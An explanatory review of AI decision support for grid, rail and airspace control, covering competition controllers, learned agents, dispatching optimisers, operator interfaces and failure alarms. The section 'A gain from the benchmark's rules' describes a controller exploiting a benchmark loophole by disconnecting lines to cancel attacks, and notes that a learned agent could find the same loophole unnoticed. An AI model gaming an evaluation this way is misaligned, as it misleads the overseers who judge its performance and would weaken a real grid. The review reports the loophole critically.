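The controller then runs a full power-flow simulation of each candidate over ten minutes, assuming it takes the action once and does nothing afterwards. Each candidate receives a penalty that rises with the square of each overload. A line at 110% of its limit adds 200 × 0.1² = 2 points, and up to four times as much if protective equipment is about to disconnect it. A line at 60% subtracts 0.4² = 0.16 points for its spare capacity, which lets the controller rank candidates that cause no overload.

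Finally, the controller takes the candidate with the lowest cost and adds the best actions from other regions one by one, as long as each addition lowers the cost. If no candidate improves on doing nothing, it normally does nothing. When a line is already overloaded, an extra check simulates 40 minutes and can replace the chosen action with one that keeps the grid running longer. In the competition, 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds.

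To find out which parts matter, Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran the controller on 764 other scenarios and switched off one part at a time.

| Version | Scenarios completed, of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Without purposely disconnecting lines to relieve overloads | 702 |
| Without the limits for scheduled outages | 700 |
| Without its own convex dispatch program | 682 |
| Without an older dispatch optimiser that it also uses | 631 |
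| Doing nothing | 152 |
| The older optimiser alone | 70 |

The older optimiser is the most valuable part tested, but on its own it did worse than doing nothing. Most of its failures came from redispatch that the generators could not deliver. The controller checks the optimiser's proposals in a simulation first. The two uses of outage factors made no difference the team could distinguish from chance, so the screening added little here, although its arithmetic is sound.

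The team had also tried learned parts in earlier versions. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, and the best network for ranking actions only equalled the hand-written cost function. A policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. These results cover only the networks the team trained, so they do not rule out that learning could help. It might, for example, make up for a gap in the controller's ten-minute simulations, which leave out unannounced outages, so an action can look good in them and still break the N-1 rule.

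### A gain from the benchmark's rules

The controller succeeds partly because of how the competition creates surprise outages. The opponent can disconnect 22 particular lines, spread over three regions. If one of these lines is already out of service when an attack on its region is due, the software cancels the attack. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore keep one selected line disconnected in each region whenever the loading is low enough.

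They report that 62 attacks took place with this tactic and 2,378 without it in their 764 scenarios. The number of completed scenarios rose from 679 to 706.

The gain would not carry over to a real grid, where a storm can hit a region that already has a line out. Disconnecting healthy lines leaves fewer paths for the power, so the next failure is more likely to overload the remaining lines. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, disconnecting one would overload the other immediately. The controller does not simulate the consequences before it opens the selected lines. Krame Kadurha and colleagues note that an attacker free to choose another target could exploit the lost redundancy.

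The tactic explains only a small part of the result. Without it, the controller faced 38 times as many attacks but still completed 89% of the scenarios, compared with 92% with it. The final score of 64.39, however, was achieved with the tactic. The cancellation rule also distorts other comparisons. A program that only reconnected lines completed 92 scenarios, compared with 152 for one that did nothing, and faced almost three times as many attacks because each repair could expose a region to attack again.

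People found this loophole and reported it. An agent trained by trial and error could also find it, and its designers might notice only that the score was going up.

### What learned agents achieve

The most encouraging recent result for learning on the grid comes from training a model to imitate a teacher. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter et al., 2025), the teacher is a simple program. Whenever a line exceeds 90% of its limit, the program simulates about 2,000 switching actions one step ahead and takes the one that leaves the lowest peak loading.

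Hassouna and colleagues kept the teacher's simulation results for every action, as "soft labels", whereas ordinary imitation would record only the best action. For example, if three actions leave peak loadings of 80%, 81% and 90%, the researchers' formula gives weights of about 73%, 27% and almost zero, while an ordinary label gives all the weight to the first action. The agent therefore learns that the first two actions are nearly as good as each other.

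The agent is a graph neural network, whose structure follows the grid's connections. During operation it ranks the actions, and a simulator checks them in that order until one brings every line below 90%. A more careful version picks, from the ten highest-ranked actions, the one that leaves the grid best able to withstand the loss of a line.

On the 2022 competition grid, the careful version scored 44.43 on average, compared with 37.91 for the teacher. Its median run lasted about four and a half days of the simulated week, a day longer than the teacher's. Most of the gain comes from soft labels, since the same type of network scored 38.28 with ordinary labels. Hassouna and colleagues suggest that the agent learns which actions work in many situations, while the teacher evaluates only the next five minutes. This seems plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately.

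These scores cannot be compared with the 2026 score of 64.39 because the competition had changed and the imitation agent used only topology actions, whereas the 2026 controller could also redispatch generators and use batteries.

Marchesini and colleagues tested reinforcement learning agents trained without a teacher. On a grid with 14 substations, a team of cooperating agents kept the grid running for 79% of the time on average. A single agent that saw the whole grid kept it running for 38% of the time, and with no action it ran for 18%. When the team was also trained to keep overloads below a set limit, its average fell to 4%.

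On the grid with 118 substations, the best of these methods failed to learn useful switching. Marchesini and colleagues give four causes:

- useful sequences of actions are extremely rare among so many;
- a remedy in one region often overloads distant lines;
- the harm shows up late or far away, so an agent cannot tell which action caused it;
- a few bad actions early on can leave the grid beyond recovery.

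Redispatch was easier to learn because an agent can adjust a generator gradually instead of choosing among thousands of arrangements. On the large grid, cooperating agents reached 58% and a single agent 67%, compared with 29% for doing nothing, but the single agent needed more than three times as much training. Dividing the work among agents helped with switching in the small grid, but with redispatch it only made learning faster.

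Marchesini and colleagues also argue that direct imitation is not feasible for switching, since operators themselves cannot solve the problem well at this scale. The soft-label result weakens that argument, because the student outperformed its teacher even though the teacher was a crude program. Imitation seems to need a teacher that can rate each option, and a simulator can do that even where no expert can.

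### Trains

Learning agents have had similar trouble with railways. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trace part of this trouble to the difference between letting a train depart and steering it. Each train departs only once but must be steered at many junctions. The Flatland simulator uses the same "forward" command for both decisions, and fewer than 15% of these commands were departures, so a single policy gets a lot of practice in steering and little in deciding when a train should enter the network.

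One policy decides whether a waiting train may depart, and another decides at each junction whether the train follows its planned route, deviates or stops. Both learned by imitating a slower program that searched through possible continuations.

In the hardest test, with 80 trains on a small map, about half the trains reached their destinations, nearly twice as many as with the other methods. At most 5% ended in a deadlock, in which trains block one another permanently. The method achieves this partly by holding trains back, sometimes for so long that they can't finish in time. With 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planner got the most trains to their destinations.

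No real railway would accept half its trains failing to arrive, but the test deliberately creates extreme congestion. All trains run at the same speed, so about 64 of the 80 are moving at once, compared with 46 when speeds vary. Two of the rival methods came from work that used varied speeds, so the comparison may favour the new method.

DB InfraGO, the Deutsche Bahn company that manages Germany's tracks, chose optimisation for the assistant it is testing with its dispatchers. Zieger and Richta (2025) explain in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* that it did so because it must not discriminate between train operators, and it is hard to show why a learned system prioritised one train over another or how good its solution is.

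The assistant takes a snapshot of the traffic and works out the possible routes and speeds of each train. It then looks for the combination of routes, speeds and train order that minimises total delay at passenger and freight stops, accounting for each train's priority. It usually plans about 20 minutes ahead and has 60 seconds to compute.

While it searches, the solver proves a lower bound on the delay that any plan must cause. If the best plan so far causes 100 minutes of delay, and the solver has proved that no plan can cause less than 92, then a better plan could reduce the delay by at most 8%. The assistant shows its recommendations only if this gap is 10% or less. A learned policy offers no such guarantee. The gap measures how close the plan comes to the best one under the priorities, but not whether those priorities are fair.

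Machine learning has a small supporting role. It predicts speed profiles for trains that the previous solution does not cover, and the solver uses them as hints about where to search first. In slides, Richta (2025) puts the performance gain at up to about 10%. A wrong hint slows the solver but cannot make the final plan unsafe or unfair, so this is a sensible place to use a method that nobody can fully explain.

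Richta also reports that dispatchers around Frankfurt followed 7,183 of 10,231 recommendations (about 70%) about the order of merging trains. Where trains ran as recommended, their punctuality relative to the timetable improved by about 100 seconds on average, with large differences between locations. This average may overstate what the other recommendations would have achieved, because dispatchers probably followed advice more often when it was clearly right.

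Deutsche Bahn is still pursuing learning-based methods for larger areas. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) presents research in which cooperating agents learn to produce detailed train schedules.

### Airspace sectors

A program that plans sectors has to group small blocks of airspace and give each group to a team of controllers. Ten blocks can be grouped in 115,975 ways, which a computer can check one by one, but twenty can be grouped in about 52 trillion. Many of these groupings are useless because they combine blocks that do not touch, but far too many remain to check one by one if the program also has to plan when to change from one grouping to the next.

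Evolutionary search is one way to deal with this. The program creates a set of random layouts, scores each one and discards the worst. It then makes new layouts by combining parts of the ones it kept or changing them slightly, and repeats the process from the scoring step until the scores stop improving.

In an invented example, four blocks in a row, A to D, are expected to hold 5, 4, 8 and 3 aircraft, and each team can handle 12. A layout that gives A to one team and the rest to another produces loads of 5 and 15, which puts the second team over its limit. A small random change then moves B to the first team. The loads become 9 and 11, both within the limit, so the new layout is kept.

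The method suits sectorisation because it needs only a score for each layout. The designer can include the number of teams, the balance between them and a penalty for frequent changes in that score, without writing them as equations that a solver can handle. The search can also produce several good layouts for the supervisor to choose from. But unlike the railway optimiser, it cannot prove how much better the best layout would be, and two runs may give different answers.

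The score is the weaker part, because a count of aircraft is a poor measure of a controller's workload. Twelve aircraft that cross and climb are harder to handle than twelve on parallel routes. A search that optimises a poor measure will find layouts that only appear to balance the workload.

### Language models in grid studies and control rooms

Language models are bad at solving large network equations, so developers have the models operate software that does this. Much of this work concerns grid studies, in which engineers examine planned outages, new connections or future scenarios and have more time than a control-room operator.

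*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how RTE connected its own grid simulator to language models. When an engineer asks, for example, what happens if a certain line fails, a planning agent breaks the request into steps and shows them to the engineer, who approves or changes the plan. Other agents then load the grid, run the simulation and summarise the violations. The simulator can return far more results than a language model can process at once, so the connecting software filters them first. In preliminary tests, the agents completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on grids of the size RTE runs. The paper gives no success rate, and it lists making long studies reliable and summaries traceable among the problems to solve before the system goes into operation.

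The company Grid Agents has measured the performance of its own system, which works in a similar way. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) reports tests on 519 tasks with grids of up to 9,241 nodes. An answer earned full marks only if it was right and the records showed that the required study had run on the correct state of the grid. This is a good test because an agent can reach the right number by luck or from memory. The system scored higher and worked faster than the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex. But none of the tasks was a study with several stages, the kind of work RTE wants to automate.

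The US research institute EPRI has developed aLLarMa, a control-room assistant that answers questions about alarms in plain English. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) shows it finding alarms that keep switching on and off, and the latest version adds basic suggestions for action. aLLarMa addresses the complaint about alarm priorities in the Nordic survey. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says that this design eliminates invented answers, but the presentation gives no error rate to support the claim. EPRI's other assistant, Raphson, is for planning studies and submits the scope of its work to an engineer for approval.

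Krame Kadurha and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to help write the code and run the experiments for their 2026 grid controller, but the finished controller contains no language model. It follows fixed rules and simulations, so engineers can reproduce each of its decisions from the same inputs.

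## Presenting options and reasons to the operator

An assistant may find several actions that would relieve an overload. Its designers can have it show only the best one, which the operator accepts or rejects, or show several with the arguments for and against each.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues for showing people several options and calls this approach "evaluative AI". An ordinary explanation gives reasons only for the action the AI has already chosen. In evaluative AI, the assistant first filters out unlikely options. The person then picks an option to examine, and the assistant gives evidence for and against it or compares it with any other option. For example, if an operator asks about switching at substation 5 to relieve line 7, the assistant might reply that the switching costs nothing and brings line 7 down to 85% of its limit, but would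 leave line 12 overloaded if a neighbouring line failed.

Miller mainly argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, whereas experts do better when they test their own ideas. He cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The trainees who quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Grid operators already use their simulators in much this way.

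Offering several options also helps when the operator has information the AI lacks. For example, if the recommended plan involves substation 5 and a crew is working there, an operator who was given four plans can choose another instead of starting again.

A single recommendation saves the operator time and effort. An operator with two minutes left cannot compare five plans properly. Also, if the AI ranks actions better than the operator does, choosing anything but its first choice will usually make the result worse. Miller partly agrees. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions when there is enough time to explore, and doubts that it will reduce mental effort. He also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

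### What experiments have found

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. People who received only a recommendation took an average of 28.9 seconds per decision, while those who could explore evidence but got no recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Accuracy did not differ detectably, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying a theme was present.

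Accuracy can hide such a shift. In an invented example, an operator reviews 200 forecasts, 100 of which will lead to an overload. The operator correctly flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones, which makes 160 correct judgements. If the operator's threshold drops by the largest amount in the experiment, but their ability to tell the cases apart stays the same, they correctly flag about 88 and wrongly flag about 31. They then make about 157 correct judgements, with about 11 more false alarms and 8 fewer missed overloads.

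Whether this is harmful depends on what the operator is judging. A lower threshold for accepting that a line may overload makes an operator more cautious, but a lower threshold for accepting that a switching plan is safe makes them less cautious. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but they recruited members of the public and compared those who knew more about the task with those who knew less, so their result is weak evidence about grid operators with years of training.

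Direct tests of evaluative AI have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that it made decisions more accurate and reduced reliance on the AI, although people rejected correct advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no improvement. In that study, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The score was the average squared error, so 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25.

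| Help from the AI | Average error score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The differences in error could be due to chance, but the extra time the evidence took was statistically significant. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence in every round. In the experiment by Le and colleagues, some evidence was visible from the start, which may partly explain the different result.

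The experiment most relevant to control rooms tested experts under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured patients who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made the correct decision more often with an AI summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. A summary alone did not detectably improve their decisions, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not statistically significant. Neither slowed the clinicians down. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view, so they could use it as a check.

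These results favour giving operators a recommendation when time is short, ideally after they have had a moment to think. They do not show that evaluative AI leads to better decisions. An extra 10 or 20 seconds would hardly matter to an operator planning the next day's operations, although comparing real grid plans takes longer than judging word puzzles.

### How GridOptions produces its plans

TenneT's GridOptions is the main example of evaluative AI in a control room. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the power flows. In the evening, operators check the next day's forecasts for overloaded lines, and GridOptions helps them decide how to arrange the substations through that next day. Its plans use only topology actions and specify an arrangement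 for every time step.

The full method has five steps:

1. A fast approximate calculation estimates the flows for every permitted arrangement at every time step, both in normal operation and after each possible failure.
2. A filter keeps the arrangements that stay within the limits for the longest periods.
3. A search links arrangements into plans for the whole day. It scores them on loading in normal operation, loading after a failure, how often the operator has to switch, how much changes each time, and how complex the arrangement is. The search runs many times with different weights on these five aims.
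4. A selection step groups the plans by the substations they use and takes the best few from each group.
5. TenneT's regular simulation software calculates the flows for the selected plans in full.

The weights in step 3 set the trade-off between switching and loading. A heavy weight on switching keeps one arrangement in place all day and results in higher loading, while a heavy weight on loading leads to more frequent switching. Step 4 makes the method "quality-diversity optimisation", a search for good solutions that also differ in kind. The plans in this table are invented to show why those differences matter.

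| Plan | Substations used | Switching times per day | Highest loading after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 5 | 4 | 91% |
| B | 2 and 5 | 4 | 92% |
| C | 2 and 5 | 3 | 93% |
| D | 7 | 1 | 97% |

A ranking by loading would put A, B and C at the top, and a fault at substation 5 would rule out all three. Grouping by substation keeps D on the list and lets the program drop B, which is almost a copy of A. On a typical day, the real method ends up with 20 to 30 plans in four or five groups.

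This version uses no machine learning, though the developers list machine learning as a way to make the system faster later. The current version is AI only in the older, broader sense that includes search and optimisation.

In its first deployment, TenneT simplified the process further. With new plans every day, operators would have faced long waits and had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT therefore ran steps 1 to 4 using data from past days and drew up a shortlist of plans, to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with the operators. Each day, the tool simulates only the shortlisted plans against the new forecast. This is a sensible compromise, but the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

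Faster computing could remove the wait. The 2026 paper *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* applies another quality-diversity method to European grid data, with a target total running time below 15 minutes. However, the method optimises single moments rather than whole days, and operators would still need time to understand the new plans.

The operator sees a table of figures with a row for each plan and a column for each time step. The figures include the highest loading with all lines in service, the highest loading after a failure, and the number of substations to change. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. From the table, the operator can open the detailed flows for one hour or a drawing of the switches at each substation. In one published example, the usual arrangement would break the N-1 rule for many hours, while an alternative removes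 every overload except one. Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, but they left a systematic analysis to a later paper.

### Eight operators try the tool

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Three of them later did larger tasks without step-by-step instructions while the researchers recorded their actions. These three operators then rated workload and usability. The researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent earlier results and the third for weaker ones.

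Using the Joint Control Framework described earlier, the researchers broke the recorded work into 20 steps. Operators first chose the day and the data, then looked for overloads under the default plan. They added alternative plans to the table only after deciding the grid needed a remedy. They then examined the alternatives the same way and finally opened the substation drawings. This order lets operators form their own view of the problem before they see a solution.

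| Measure | Operators | Score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the use that designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Consistency between operators | 3 | 99.3 |
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Trust | 8 | 69.2 |

Four operators completed all 11 tasks without help, two needed help only with the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. Nobody failed a task. The overall usability score does not show one weaker rating, for how well the tool was integrated, which is consistent with the complaint about too many separate applications.

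These scores are good evidence that operators can use GridOptions, but little evidence that it improves decisions, because nobody did the same tasks without it or with a single recommendation. The workload score of zero came from three people who already knew the tool and were under no particular pressure, and it would probably be higher on a stormy evening. Viebahn and colleagues, several of whom work for TenneT, acknowledge that stress could change the results and that the test included no cases in which the AI offered a poor plan.

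### What GridOptions still lacks

The developers list many possible extensions, including redispatch, a larger area, voltage limits and a picture of the whole network. They also want to check plans against measurements from the day itself, because the forecasts are often wrong.

Miller wanted people to choose which ideas to examine, but GridOptions users can choose only among the plans on its list. They cannot enter a plan of their own and compare it with the others, which is the tool's most important gap as evaluative AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding this feature.

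In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) propose a successor that would let operators steer the search. They listened to TenneT operators think aloud as they worked and concluded that the right number of plans depends on the time left.

- **In real time**, the overload is certain and the operator has minutes. The operator narrows the search to a region and a time limit, and the AI quickly produces options from which the operator takes one plan.
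- **Later the same day**, the forecast may still change. The operator fixes the arrangement of one substation and asks the AI to optimise the next, which builds up a series of steps to use if congestion gets worse.
- **For the next day**, forecasts may disagree about where congestion will occur. The operator asks for plans for two of them and has the AI test each plan against the other forecast.

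This is better than choosing one style for every decision, and it fits the experiments above. Koster and colleagues have not reported a test with users, and other developers seem to be no further ahead. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, judged in a benchmarking report that the user interfaces of topology tools were underdeveloped for control rooms.

### Drawing the limits of safe action

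A list of plans shows what the AI found, but not what else the operator could safely do. Ecological interface design addresses this by drawing the limits of safe action on the screen. Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed the approach around 1990 for industrial plants.

In the opening example, two parallel lines each carry 60 of a permitted 100 megawatts. A screen can plot one line's flow horizontally and the other's vertically, which puts the present state at (60, 60), inside the square formed by the two limits. But if either line fails, the other has to carry both flows, so the N-1 rule requires the two flows to add up to no more than 100 megawatts. On the plot, this limit is a diagonal that cuts the square in half, and the present state lies beyond it because the flows total 120 megawatts.

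The operator can see from the drawing that the total has to fall by 20 megawatts. The operator can also see that shifting power from one line to the other won't help, because it moves the point parallel to the diagonal and so never reaches the safe side.

In air traffic control, geometry limits which headings and speeds are safe. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude must stay 5 nautical miles apart and are now 40 miles apart. They will come too close if one moves, relative to the other, in a direction within about 7 degrees of straight towards it. At 20 miles, that angle is about 14 degrees. A display can calculate this for all nearby traffic and shade the headings and speeds that the controller must not give to a selected aircraft. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed such displays, called solution space diagrams. The controller can choose any unshaded combination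 and can see the options shrink while waiting.

Such a display could make even a single AI recommendation easier to check. If the AI's proposal appears as a point on the same drawing, the controller can see whether it is safe and how close it is to the limit, without knowing how the AI found it.

The approach works best when only a few known limits matter. A grid with 186 lines has far too many limits for one drawing, so a designer has to choose which to show and may leave out the one that matters. The approach also suits airspace sectorisation poorly, because a team's workload has no exact limit to draw.

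### One list of tasks instead of many alarms

Even a well-designed screen adds clutter if it is one of dozens. Hypervision combines the separate tools in one interface and organises it around tasks instead of alarms. Koster and colleagues say it aims to bring the right information to the right person at the right time and to track progress on each task.

Suppose a line fails in a storm. One program raises an alarm about the line, another about an overload nearby and a third about low voltage. With separate tools, the operator must work out that all three alarms have the same cause. A hypervision screen would show one task, such as "relieve line 7 by 9:10", with the three alarms, the possible remedies and the name of the person handling it.

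InteractiveAI, an open-source prototype that the AI4REALNET project uses, follows this approach by showing alerts, the state of the network and the assistant's recommendations in one interface. Koster and colleagues propose a successor to GridOptions that shows congestion on a timeline from the present to 48 hours ahead. One panel shows the expected overloads, a panel below it shows the plans the operator has saved, and the lowest tracks searches the operator has requested. The panels share a time axis, so the operator can see which overload each plan would relieve.

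Hypervision depends on grouping alarms correctly. If the software treats two separate faults as one task, the operator may fix one and believe both are fixed. Operators therefore still need a quick way to see the original alarms. Neither Koster and colleagues nor Leyli-abadi and colleagues report measuring whether hypervision saves time or prevents errors.

### Explanation and transparency

An explanation gives the operator the AI's reason for a proposal, for example that switching at substation 5 would move a fifth of line 7's flow to a line with spare capacity. Transparency, as used here, means that the operator can see what the AI is doing now, such as which lines it is monitoring, which forecast it is using and whether it is about to act. Researchers often use both terms more loosely, and some treat explanation as one kind of transparency.

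An operator who has to approve a plan needs to know the reasons for it. In joint decision-making, the operator also needs to see what the AI is about to do, to avoid the double remedy described earlier. An explanation given afterwards, however good, would come too late to prevent it.

There is little evidence that either improves performance. In the income experiment, people who saw both a recommendation and evidence took 16 seconds longer than those who saw only the recommendation, but were not detectably more accurate. Some of the earlier studies Kornowicz reviews found that explanations helped, while others found that they made no difference. In some, greater transparency slowed people down or made the AI harder to understand. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) still leaves open whether explanations improve decisions beyond the effect of the prediction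 itself.

Designers can't decide how much an AI should explain just by asking users what they like. Miller cites experiments in which even explanations with no useful information made people overconfident. The eight GridOptions users also disagreed about how much transparency they needed. A sensible design would therefore keep explanations short, let operators ask for more, and always show actions the AI is about to take.

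### Support beyond recommendations

Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025), in *The supportive AI framework*, share Zinsli and colleagues' doubt that people can judge an AI's advice. They want AI to support the operator's own thinking, learning and motivation as well. Their framework has four forms of support. This table draws on the network control examples in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* (Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues, 2026).

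| Form of support | What the AI does | Control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (part of what the framework calls "transparency") | Provides information and reasons | Shows how a disruption in one part of the network is causing trouble in another |
| Exploration | Lets the operator try out ideas | Simulates two decisions and compares their effects before the operator chooses |
| Prompting reflection ("animation") | Asks questions or points out anomalies | Asks which signs led the operator to expect an overload |
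| Mirroring | Shows operators their own habits | Shows a dispatcher that they regularly favour one type of train |

Exploration is the closest to evaluative AI and the easiest to justify, since operators already test their ideas in simulators. Prompts for reflection need more careful timing. A question about the operator's reasoning could expose a mistake when there is an hour to decide, but would be a nuisance with two minutes left. Mirroring probably belongs after the shift. It also requires the employer to record how individual operators make decisions, and they may reasonably ask who else will see the results.

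The framework comes from theories of decision-making and learning, and Hamouche and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual. They say AI4REALNET is developing working versions and plans to evaluate them.

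## Signalling when the AI may be wrong

Operators save little time with the AI if they check every recommendation in full, but they will eventually carry out a bad one if they check none. It would help if the assistant raised an alarm when its advice was likely to fail. Alarms have to come early enough for operators to act on them and be rare enough that operators still take them seriously.

The aim is calibrated reliance, in which operators follow the AI when it is likely to be right and override it when it is likely to be wrong. Operators over-rely on the AI when they follow advice they should have rejected, and under-rely on it when they reject advice they should have followed. Operating logs contain evidence of both errors, but the overall acceptance rate does not reveal it, as the following invented example shows.

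| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations followed, of 950 | 890 | 850 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 50 | 10 | 50 |
| All recommendations followed, of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Both operators accept 90% of the advice. Operator A catches 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes. Operator B catches none and also rejects 100 good recommendations, so B relies on the AI both too much and too little. The 70% acceptance rate among dispatchers around Frankfurt therefore does not show whether their reliance was well calibrated.

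To fill in such a table, a company has to find out whether the rejected recommendations would have worked, usually by replaying them in a simulator. Response times are a clue that takes less work to collect. Approving a recommendation within seconds, without simulating it first, suggests over-reliance, although an experienced operator may simply recognise a routine remedy.

### Alarms on a budget

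Agents from L2RPN competitions before 2021 still failed too often to run a grid alone. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) argues that an imperfect agent can earn trust if it warns operators when it is at risk of failing. RTE had already turned this idea into a competition in 2021, and *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

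Each agent ran about a third of the 118-substation grid through 24 simulated weeks. It could raise an alarm at any time, but had to identify which of three areas was in trouble. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, enough for one alarm every 16 hours. An agent with less than one unit left could not raise an alarm. The budget stood in for a human operator's attention, since no operators took part. In a real control room, it could vary with the operator's measured workload.

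The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout. Alarms less than 10 minutes ahead were too late for an operator to study the problem, and alarms more than an hour ahead were too vague, so neither counted. Within that window, the score was:

alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) ÷ 25)²] × area factor

The area factor was 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. A warning 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored 100 × 0.84 × 0.67, or about 56. The paper prints the formula without the square, but the individual scores it reports fit only the squared version. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200 points, and a week without a blackout scored 100. Alarms made up 30% of the final score, and operating cost the rest.

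The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. In 6 of the 7 failures without a valid alarm, the agent's best alarm came only 10 minutes before the failure, often just after the loss of an important high-voltage line. The agents were worse at locating the trouble. Judging by the scores, they named the wrong area in 8 of the 9 valid alarms.

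The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the about 130 days it survived, and correctly flagged five failures. The scoring did little to discourage this, because an alarm in a week without a blackout used up some of the budget but brought no other penalty. Some of those alarms may still have been reasonable, as the agent could have been in real difficulty and then recovered.

The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them relieved the overload. This worked better than raising an alarm at every overload, which was roughly what the runner-up did, often using up its budget.

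Marot and colleagues also tested a basic rule that raises an alarm whenever one line is out of service and another is overloaded. On 24 month-long scenarios, the rule gave valid warnings in 14 when the agent did nothing, but in only 10 when the agent used simulation to choose remedies. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised these numbers to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the problems that are easy to spot, so its remaining failures are harder to predict.

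Later versions of the Grid2Op simulator have a more specific "alert" feature, in which the agent names the power lines whose sudden loss it may not be able to handle. The software evaluates each alert after an attack. A warning that the agent may fail if line 12 trips is more useful to an operator than a general warning about a region.

### Predicting an agent's failure

A separate program can also learn to recognise when an agent is about to fail. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, ran three agents, one of which did nothing, through 1,662 weekly scenarios ten times each and collected almost 40,000 failures. They then trained models to tell whether the grid would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes or was safe for now.

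The best model, which combines many small decision trees, chose correctly among these four answers 82% of the time. It distinguished failure from survival with 87% accuracy and did equally well on a separate set of scenarios. More than half of its 30 most useful inputs measured how long particular lines had been overloaded.

The model was much less certain when there was more time to act. For situations 25 minutes from failure, it still put the average probability of survival at 38%. A sudden line loss can bring down a grid that looked healthy, and such a loss cannot be predicted from current measurements. About a tenth of the failures came from the loss of one particular line, which left the agents no remedy. An alarm does not help in those cases, and preventing them requires changing the grid or the permitted actions.

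Newer methods distinguish two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the world, for example from wind that nobody can forecast exactly. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, for example when the grid is in a state that was absent from the agent's training. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) warns that learned agents may fail in such unfamiliar states, and that attackers can create misleading ones by falsifying measurements. Operators can prepare a second plan when the wind is uncertain, but they have reason to doubt the AI itself when the grid is in an unfamiliar state.

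AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, open-source software from the AI4REALNET project, uses both:

1. A forecaster predicts load and generation an hour ahead and estimates how far off it may be.
2. A neural network that imitates the agent estimates how unfamiliar the current state is.
3. A power-flow program simulates the loss of each critical line in the forecast state.
4. A classifier uses the results to predict whether the agent would fail after that loss.
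5. One language model writes the prediction as a short rule, and another criticises it.

Step 2 measures unfamiliarity by dividing the number of possible actions by the network's total evidence score, in which every action starts at 1. With 10 actions and no evidence, the result is 10 ÷ 10 = 1, or complete ignorance. If familiar training cases raise the total to 50, the result falls to 0.2.

In live tests, the software alerts the operator only if the rule predicts a failure and a simulation of the line loss confirms it. In a sample run, it warned 60 and 40 minutes before the agent failed. One run is not enough to show how often it would miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The plain-English rules also need checking, because in one of the project's examples the code predicts failure when unfamiliarity is at least 0.79, but the sentence for the operator reads "at most 0.79".

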